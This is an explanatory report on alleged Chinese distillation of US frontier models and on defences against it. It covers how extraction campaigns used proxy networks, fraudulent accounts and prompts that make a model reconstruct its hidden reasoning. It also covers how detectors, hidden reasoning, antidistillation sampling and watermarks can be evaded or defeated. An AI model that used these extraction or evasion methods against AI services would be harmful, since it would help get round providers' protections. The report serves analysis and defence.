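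SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, although the four figures add up to 45.35 million. SCSP apparently added Anthropic's rounded 16 million to the Alibaba figure. It warns that nobody has independently verified the counts, which cover different periods.

The DeepSeek prompts that Anthropic describes were well suited to training a reasoning model. In some, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, which produces a substitute for a hidden reasoning trace. In others, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces later in its campaign.

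Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, the observations of other providers. It traced DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Its case against MiniMax is the most detailed, because Anthropic found that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the traffic with the company's announced plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign's operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

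Anthropic published its conclusions and one approximate example of a prompt, but no records that an outsider could check, although it wrote that it was making the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. Most importantly, it did not explain how it separated distillation from ordinary use. The operators bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude through large networks of accounts and mix the requests of unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Programmers in China who only want help with their own code have to use similar services.

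A single account's activity reveals little about a distillation campaign. The Alibaba-linked campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear only when variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The number of exchanges also doesn't translate directly into an amount of training material. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train R1's student models. If each exchange yielded one example, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could have supplied about 16 sets of that size, and DeepSeek's 150,000 less than a fifth of one. But an agent repairing a large program may need dozens of exchanges to produce a single example.

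### What the US government added

On 23 April the White House repeated the accusation in general terms. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said this let them release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

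NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026) adds StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", premium subscriptions shared by teams of developers, and software that switched routes whenever a provider blocked one.

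The agencies also name the American models that most of the companies used. StepFun, for example, allegedly collected answers from several versions of Claude and GPT-5 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code for its own programming and inserted instructions telling the tool it was a MiniMax product, perhaps to keep Anthropic's name out of the output.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. The inference is weak, because a company can collect a lot of data and gain little from it. The volume of data collected is also small compared with the rest of a model's training data. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, while the models distilled from R1 needed an estimated 4 billion tokens of worked solutions. A few billion well-chosen tokens can change how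 a model reasons, but they can't replace its pre-training.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data obtained by distillation. The figure is incomplete, but DeepSeek said in its V3 report that it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

### Do the advisory's dates work?

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and the first version of R1 in January 2025. At most three of the 12 models existed by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and a "GPT-4 Mini" that may be GPT-4o mini.

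DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, however, and these fit much of the list:

| American model on the list | Release | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025), R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
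| GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus (September 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

GPT-5 could therefore have helped train a later version of V3, but not any version of R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give, so either the period or the list is wrong. The sentence may be a careless summary of a longer campaign.

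The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, among the models used to improve MiniMax's M2, which had come out that October. The dates would fit if they meant M2.1, the December update. For Moonshot, they list gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose answers can be collected without a fraudulent account.

A more surprising omission from the agencies' DeepSeek list is OpenAI's o1, which was the leading reasoning model when DeepSeek was preparing R1 and which many people suspected DeepSeek of copying. The three older models on the list could have supplied good prose and factual answers, but they did not write the kind of long reasoning traces that made R1 successful. The advisory therefore supports the charge against DeepSeek's later models better than it supports the original charge about R1.

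### Could Fable 5 have taught Kimi K3?

In July, within days of Kimi K3's launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it. He said the company had an internal platform that switched rapidly between several ways of reaching American models. He also accused it of buying servers with Nvidia GB300 chips, which US export controls bar from China, and of using such chips in Thailand. If Moonshot had more advanced chips than outsiders assumed, it had less need of another company's answers, and distillation explains less of K3's quality.

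The September advisory repeats the claim, saying that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. But Anthropic released Fable 5 around 9 June and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, about five weeks later. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, which may have left Moonshot only a few days of easy access.

Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on post-training at Ai2. In *How distillation is used today*, he thinks that on this schedule Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as K3's teacher, though he does not say the timing made an impact impossible.

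Collecting 800,000 exchanges would have taken about 30 hours at the rate Anthropic reported for the Alibaba-linked operators. Fortune (2026) gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens, so 4 billion tokens would cost $200,000. Moonshot, which had raised $2 billion in May, could afford that. Training on the data takes longer. Pre-training a model of K3's size lasts weeks or months, and Fable 5 came out too late to influence most of it. Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers in a late round of fine-tuning, but would then have had little time for the reinforcement learning that normally follows.

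Moonshot published Fable 5's results on 80 programming tasks alongside K3's, so it certainly had some access to the model. Companies routinely test competitors' models this way. In a provider's records, a few thousand test questions from a competitor might look much like the start of a distillation campaign.

K3 also sometimes calls itself Claude. A screenshot of one such answer spread online after the launch. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis that found a significant share of such answers. Lambert attributes them to fine-tuning on text in which Claude names itself. They are reasonable evidence that K3's training data included Claude's output, but they can't show which version of Claude wrote it or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately.

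Claude has also misidentified itself as a Chinese model. *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?* (Gjorgjievski, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sometimes said it was Qwen when users asked in Chinese what model it was. Gjorgjievski thinks the likely causes are stray text in the training data, sensitivity to the wording of the question and possibly proxy services that passed requests to another model. A model can pick up another model's name by accident if it is trained on web pages full of chatbot conversations.

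If Claude did contribute to K3, the contribution more plausibly came from earlier versions. Anthropic had reported 3.4 million exchanges with Moonshot accounts by February, and the agencies list five other Claude models that Moonshot used, going back to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Answers from those models were available months before K3 was finished. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the two governments objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

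### What Chinese documents record

Reuters reporters found evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers by reviewing more than 300 Chinese records, including research papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and official policy documents. Their article of 17 November 2026, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Researchers described collecting answers, code and solutions from American models, companies built software to automate the work, and specialist workers prepared the material for training.

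The earliest example Reuters reported is the Shanghai Jiao Tong University experiment with solutions from o1. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, and trained a smaller model to do that planning. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was economic, because a team can pay once for an answer to a hard question and reuse it in training.

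These are the developers' own accounts, so there is little doubt that the practice is common. But in these examples the work was openly published, the OpenAI models used as teachers were often far from the newest, and the student models were mostly small. The examples don't show that K3 or any other leading Chinese model owes its performance to secret distillation campaigns.

The Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell anyone to distil American models. In January 2026, eight agencies included support for distillation in a manufacturing policy package because smaller models are cheaper to run in factories. Distilling a Chinese teacher model would also serve that purpose. This encouragement falls short of the direction from Beijing that a reader might infer from the American advisory, which claimed only that the government probably knew about the campaigns.

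Chinese developers have become unsure of the rules. One person told Reuters they had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins.

### The replies, and who else distils

The accused companies have said very little. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's June letter, according to The Edge Singapore. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the advisory. DeepSeek had addressed the earlier suspicion during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It told reviewers that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had been trained on AI-generated text from the web.

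China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges against Chinese companies baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July, citing the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. This timing is a fair objection to the claim about Fable 5, but a weak one to claims of distillation in general, because a company can distill older models. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It repeated these points after the advisory and, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), also complained that security agencies were intervening on behalf of private companies.

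American developers also use Chinese models as teachers. According to Fortune, Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released on 15 July 2026. The programming company Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 partly on answers from Qwen. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) cites several recent launches as evidence that the borrowing goes both ways.

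The two kinds of borrowing differ in whether the developer gave permission. Moonshot and Alibaba publish weights for others to use, while Anthropic says that the Chinese operators opened fraudulent accounts and broke its terms. SCSP, which wants to stop the campaigns, also treats authorisation as the key distinction. The Chinese ministry is right that companies in both countries use the technique, but it does not address how the operators got access.

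Critics also call American companies hypocritical because they trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, much of it without asking. Ground News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Labs Used 24,000 Fake Accounts to Copy Claude* includes a headline calling Anthropic's complaint ironic "When You Consider How It Built Claude". In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.

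The comparison weakens Anthropic's moral position more than its factual claims. An author whose book was used without permission has at least as good a grievance as a company whose customer broke a contract. The comparison also makes it harder to call distillation theft of intellectual property, because a rule broad enough to forbid learning from a model's answers might also forbid learning from an author's books. American companies could reply that their terms of service are contracts, whereas someone who reads a library book hasn't signed a contract with its author.

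### The main reason or one of several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. Anthropic has publicly taken a more moderate position than the official, saying the progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

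Lambert thinks distillation matters mostly in supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on the teacher's reasoning, typically with about a million prompts, so that it starts to reason in a useful way. A long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follows. As companies spend more on these later steps, the initial fine-tuning contributes a smaller share of the final performance. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

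He agrees with the accusers that Chinese developers get hold of reasoning that the American providers mean to hide, and says the data would be much less useful without it. He also accepts that DeepSeek used Claude in something like reinforcement learning, but thinks there were too few samples to have had much effect. He further argues that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, which fits the OpenThoughts result that QwQ-32B taught better than R1. A Chinese company might therefore lose little by switching to an open-weight teacher.

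Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese progress would not slow much if American companies cut off all access to their models. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some of its practice problems, and distillation is a cheap way to produce one. A developer can also let the model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successful attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples. In his view, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and scoring the attempts reliably, and training on a teacher model's answers does not solve either of them.

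Millidge adds that American companies distil too, but from people. They pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to hire experts who solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of such experts, and its companies copy from models mainly because models are cheaper and easier to manage. Zyphra also copies from models, so Millidge knows the method directly and has a reason to defend it.

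The official and Millidge disagree partly because they use "main reason" differently. The official is describing what Chinese companies did, while Millidge is asking what they would have done without distillation. Distillation could have produced much of the recent gain even if other methods could have replaced it within months using more computing. The extra computing may be considerable, since DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model did much worse on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone than after training on R1's solutions. Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a severalfold saving in computing also falls between the two positions.

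The timing of China's progress does little to support the official's view. SCSP's approximate reading of an Epoch AI chart puts the American lead at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before nearly all the campaigns the agencies describe, and the lead grew again while those campaigns were under way. But Chinese companies may have distilled earlier models without anyone noticing, and a few well-timed releases can change such a chart substantially. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation and that benchmark data can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

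A controlled comparison would be much better evidence. A developer could train the same base model twice with the same computing power, once with the American answers and once with answers from its own earlier models or from hired experts, and then run the full reinforcement learning on both. The difference between the two final models would measure what the American model had contributed. If reinforcement learning erased most of the difference seen after fine-tuning, Lambert and Millidge would be right. Chinese companies may have run this test privately, but they have little reason to publish a result that embarrasses them.

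Investigators could also match the providers' records of what the operators asked and when against the developer's records of which examples entered each of the student's training runs. Neither set is enough alone, because a company may discard what it collects or buy the same answers from someone else.

Outsiders without access to either can compare the two theories by watching what happens after a provider closes a route. If the official is right, Chinese models should fall behind within one or two releases, especially at tasks where the American models had recently pulled ahead. If Millidge is right, they should keep improving at roughly the same pace but at higher cost. New chip restrictions at the same time would make the results harder to interpret, and Washington announced more of them on 16 November, the day before Reuters published its review.

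## Making copies harder to obtain and less useful

Model providers want to block operators who collect their models' answers to train copies, without driving away honest customers whose usage looks similar. Weapon makers have long faced a similar problem. They can't prevent every missile from landing unexploded or every customer from changing sides, so they try to limit what an engineer could learn by examining one of their weapons.

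### Protected chips and weaker exports

Anti-tamper design makes a product hard to examine without destroying what the examiner wants. The US Defense Department has had a policy on it since 1999. Designers can encrypt a weapon's software or coat a chip so that removing the coating damages the circuit. The military keeps most of its results secret, but commercial chips use similar protection. In February 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had read the protected data in a security chip made by the German company Infineon, after about six months of work. Infineon replied that it knew such an attack was possible but that few people had the skill for it. The skill and time required would deter a laptop thief, but they protect a missile less well, because a government has to succeed only once.

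The Soviet Union sold weaker versions of its aircraft abroad. The MiG-23MS fighters it supplied to Egypt in the 1970s had the radar of the older MiG-21 and no missiles that could hit a target beyond the pilot's sight. Egypt soon fell out with Moscow and passed several of its MiG-23s to the United States and China. Engineers there could examine the airframe, the engine and the swing wings, but not the better radar. The downgrade also hurt Egypt, which had bought the fighters in good faith and got them without their main advantage.

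A model provider can likewise keep its best model for a few customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, though for a different stated reason.

### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the full model, so the owner has to prevent the theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably stop.

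| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
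| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that doing so would require help from the national security community. For the near term, it advised companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and harden the software used for that access.

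A company can also limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a provider runs a model the size of Kimi K3, about 1.56 TB, for a million people who each use 20,000 output tokens a day. At roughly four bytes a token, the answers total 80 GB a day. If the provider caps outgoing data at twice that, customers would not notice, but a thief using all the spare capacity would need about 20 days to copy the weights, compared with three and a half hours on an unrestricted gigabit connection. If each person used a million tokens a day, the answers would total 4 TB, and the same rule would leave enough spare capacity to copy the weights in under ten hours. The limit therefore works best for a service with modest traffic, and it works only if somebody is watching for unusual transfers.

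Anthropic described such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. It listed more than 100 controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and banning unapproved software on staff computers. The company aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders but said the standard did not cover sophisticated state attackers, which places the standard at around SL3. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun to block internet connections from its sensitive systems unless staff specifically approved them.

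SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights. The companies write these descriptions themselves, and in autumn 2026 Ro Khanna was still asking five companies for details of their security. Security controls burden the companies' researchers most, because they work with the weights every day and have to wait for approvals.

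### Watching accounts and traffic

Protecting the weights doesn't stop distillation, because the copier uses answers that the provider sends out deliberately. The September advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI recommends stronger identity checks on accounts. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the advisory also lists warning signs, such as continuous use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits and groups of accounts that act together. Honest customers can also show these signs. A hospital may process records all night, and a software company may open 200 accounts in one morning. Identity checks also shut out people who can't or won't provide documents.

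Providers can look at the questions as well. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare batches of incoming questions with past questions from ordinary users. Their program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the ordinary batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

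Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if both batches come from the same kind of user and grows as they differ. The researchers compared ordinary batches with each other and set the alarm threshold at the score that 95 percent of those comparisons stayed below, so a provider needs no examples of attacks to choose it.

In tests on 14 pairs of attack questions and ordinary questions, in batches of 1,500, the method raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of ordinary batches and caught every batch that consisted only of attack questions. It caught 93.7 percent of batches when attack questions made up a tenth of the batch, and 59.0 percent when they made up a twentieth. One rival method caught 70.5 percent of batches at a twentieth, but raised false alarms on 14.2 percent of ordinary batches.

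If a provider checked 100,000 batches a day and 100 of them contained one-tenth attack traffic, a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent would produce about 300 false alarms alongside about 94 correct ones. Staff would then need other evidence before closing an account.

The detector also needs clean records of ordinary use. When attack questions made up 5 percent of those records, it raised false alarms on 62.7 percent of ordinary batches. A provider that has served disguised operators for a year may well have such questions in its records. The researchers worked offline, mostly with published collections of questions, which are more uniform than a real service's traffic. Two attacks designed to look more ordinary reduced detection at the one-in-twenty level from 84 percent to 70 and 78 percent, but the student models' accuracy also fell, from 76 percent to 67.

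A later benchmark with the same lead author, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences against several ways of distilling a model and gives a less favourable picture. The MMD detector recognised an attack that generated its own follow-up questions, but it could hardly distinguish ordinary use from an attack that drew on existing collections of questions.

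The advisory also asks companies to share IP addresses, query volumes and timing patterns. This would help them detect campaigns spread over several providers, because each provider sees only its own traffic. It would also give more companies information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

### Hiding the reasoning

A complete solution teaches a student model far more than a bare result, so providers have an obvious reason to withhold the working. OpenAI returns only summaries of the reasoning traces of its o-series models, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 4, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

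*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared this with other ways of changing a model's answers. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general writing. Jiang applied one defence at a time to the stored answers and fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on each altered set. Jiang also measured how each defence affected the teacher's own scores, since honest customers would receive the same altered answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The teacher's scores under each defence are calculated from the proportional losses Jiang reports.

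| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heaviest rewording by another model | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| Deliberate errors in 30 percent of answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Final answer only | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the working was the only measure that did the student much harm, and it did so only in mathematics. The student became worse at mathematics than it had been before training, probably because it had learned to skip the steps. Its programming score did not fall, perhaps because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning a student needs.

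Hiding a model's reasoning after it has solved a problem should not make the final answer worse, so the teacher's fall to 12.6 percent suggests that the procedure also lost or spoiled many correct answers. If so, the student was learning from answers that lacked reasoning and were often bad. A provider that hid reasoning competently would probably harm its customers much less than the table implies, and might harm the student less too.

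Jiang's copier also asked each question only once and trained on every answer, while a more careful one would discard wrong answers. But the teacher and student came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier than usual.

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, honest customers can't check how the model reached a conclusion, and they usually still pay for the hidden tokens. Hiding the reasoning is also incomplete protection, since the operators that Anthropic described had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In October 2026, Anthropic added a further restriction called "preserved thinking", which prevents users from modifying the history of a conversation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). This presumably also stops developers from editing that history for ordinary reasons, such as correcting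 a mistake.

### Altering the answers

The advisory goes further for suspected operators, suggesting that providers could vary their responses, present correct information through different lines of reasoning, make their style inconsistent, or switch the customer to a weaker model without saying so. Once they confirm malicious distillation, they could also alter the answers without notice, though they should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes.

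DistillGuard found little evidence that the stylistic measures work. Rewording had no consistent effect on the student at any strength, and at the heaviest setting the student did slightly better at mathematics than with no defence. Rewording also lowered the teacher's programming score by 9 to 12 percent, because it sometimes broke working code. Deliberate errors reduced mathematics performance far more for the teacher's users than for the student.

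The advisory's other suggestion is differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's output. The agencies accept that this can make answers less accurate, and Jiang thinks text would need too much noise for the method to be practical.

Savani and colleagues introduced a more targeted method, antidistillation sampling, in 2025. It steers the teacher model's output towards tokens that are predicted to damage a student model trained on them. In the original tests, the student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy when the teacher lost 20 percent.

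Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,231 school mathematics problems, changing only their assumptions about how many requests the copier can send, how many different prompts the copier has and what the API allows. Simple cleaning of the collected text, which needs no further access to the teacher, recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered nearly all of it at the defence's three weakest settings. An additional input option, which some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its newer models, brought the student almost back to normal at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful.

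The researchers' argument about the number of requests applies to any defence that spoils answers. An honest customer who gets a wrong answer will ask again, so a fair test has to let the copier ask at least as often. A stronger defence makes customers ask more often, so the copier should be allowed more requests as well. When the researchers set the copier's limit this way, the student model recovered almost completely from the stronger settings too.

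In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the same defence hindered one method of distillation and had little effect on two others. Rewriting reasoning traces did modest but more consistent damage. Each main comparison used only 1,000 queries, far fewer than DeepSeek's 800,000 examples, so differences of a point or two may be noise. One student trained on watermarked answers scored two points higher than the student trained on ordinary ones.

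Some providers already alter what their systems send. According to Libon and colleagues, the leaked source code of Claude Code includes a measure that inserts invented tools into the model's instructions. A model trained on records of those sessions would learn about tools that don't exist.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects to the secrecy that the agencies recommend, because every wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers with no way of knowing it. The objection is strong, especially since even the best detector produces false alarms. A customer whose account is closed can appeal, but one who receives subtly worse medical or engineering advice may act on it.

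### A defence that single accounts would not notice

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not change the quality of each answer. A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, which is why it can answer the same question in different ways. Under this method, the random numbers depend on the topic of the question and on how many questions about that topic the account has already asked. A single account gets answers as varied as before. But when 50 accounts each ask their first question about the same topic, the model uses the same random numbers for all of them, so their answers are more alike than they would otherwise be.

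A distiller with many accounts therefore collects less variety than he paid for. Suppose *K* accounts each ask *T* questions, and together the questions cover *N* topics. With ordinary sampling, the theoretical limit on the gap between the student's error in training and its error on new questions shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). The defence changes this term to 1/√(*NT*) and adds some error from treating different questions as one topic. With 24,000 accounts and 500 topics, the defence would make the square-root term √(24,000 / 500), or about seven, times larger. It would achieve little if the questions covered as many topics as there were accounts.

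In the main test, a large Qwen model answered ten versions of each question, and the researchers trained three small models on the answers.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
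| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students kept between 56 and 81 percent of their gains, so the defence made distillation less efficient but didn't prevent it. The test also favoured the defence, because ten versions of one question mostly fall under the same topic. Diao and colleagues expect the defence to work less well against someone who asks about many subjects to copy a model's general abilities.

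The defence disadvantages honest users with several accounts. A research group that asks the same question from many accounts to measure how much the answers vary would underestimate the variation. The researchers recommend giving such groups separate access without the defence.

### Watermarks

A watermark can help a provider detect copying, but it doesn't prevent it. The provider makes the model favour certain words according to a secret rule, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text that readers don't notice. A student model trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern, and the provider can test for it later. Such evidence would have been useful in the dispute over Kimi K3.

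Liu and colleagues tested three watermarks of this kind and found none reliable. One often left no detectable signal in the student, one worked clearly against only one method of distillation, and one sometimes gave a weaker signal in students that had learned from watermarked text than in students that hadn't. They also tested a method without watermarks, which compares a suspect model's answers to special questions with the original model's answers. It did not consistently rank real students above unrelated models, so a provider that relied on it might wrongly accuse a company of copying.

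The watermarks did little harm to the answers, but trying to remove them does more harm to the copier's model. When the researchers rewrote the watermarked answers before training, the harsher of two methods lowered the student model's accuracy by 5 to 11 points.

### What the law allows

Companies may usually take apart a product they have lawfully bought. In 1974 the US Supreme Court counted reverse engineering among the fair and honest ways to discover a trade secret, and the 2016 federal trade secrets law explicitly excludes it from its definition of improper means. Patents still apply, so a copier who learns how a patented part works might still be barred from making it.

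In *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (2002), Pamela Samuelson and Suzanne Scotchmer explain why this rule generally does innovators little harm. Reverse engineering normally takes time and money, which gives the original maker a chance to recover its investment before competitors arrive. They would consider restrictions when a particular technique makes copying so cheap and quick that this chance disappears. One of their examples is using a finished boat hull to make a mould for copies. Florida banned this, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1989.

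Distillation is between these cases. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that it may cut a copier's computing costs several-fold, and the copier can start as soon as a model is on sale. But the copier still needs a strong base model and must do their own reinforcement learning, so distillation alone does not produce a finished model.

The clearest legal complaint against a distiller is breach of the provider's terms of service. Such a case would be hard to win against an anonymous reseller or a company in China. Copyright helps little, because the US Copyright Office does not register model-written text that lacks enough human authorship.

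The argument over whether distillation is theft is therefore mainly about trade secrets. A distiller can say that he studied answers the provider sold him, which sounds like reverse engineering. The provider can reply that the distiller lied to open the accounts, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret. A 2020 appeals court decision, *Compulife v. Newman*, partly supports the provider. A competitor had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website, and the court held that collecting so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. However, Compulife's database was a recognised trade secret, and a court would still have to decide what secret a model's answers contain.

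The American agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the abuse they identify is coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and efforts to get around providers' controls.

### What Washington has done

White House memorandum NSTM-4, of 23 April 2026, made distillation a matter of national policy. WYSU (2026) described it as a vow to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models. According to Axios, the memorandum warned that, besides doing commercial harm, distillation can remove safeguards meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

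The government had imposed few consequences by the autumn. Several people had proposed putting the accused companies on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. According to Zhou, the department had not listed any of them over distillation by mid-October. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to list them and Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the theft of American models, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. She argues that stopping distillation would give American companies more time to develop their models safely. This depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress and on whether the American companies would use the time for safety.

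Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a milder bill in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to agree with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor argued that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The bill went to the House science committee.

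Congress moved faster on hardware. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. The package still had to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Chip controls would slow a Chinese developer's training wherever its data came from, and officials can count chips more easily than they can tell a distiller's questions from an ordinary customer's.

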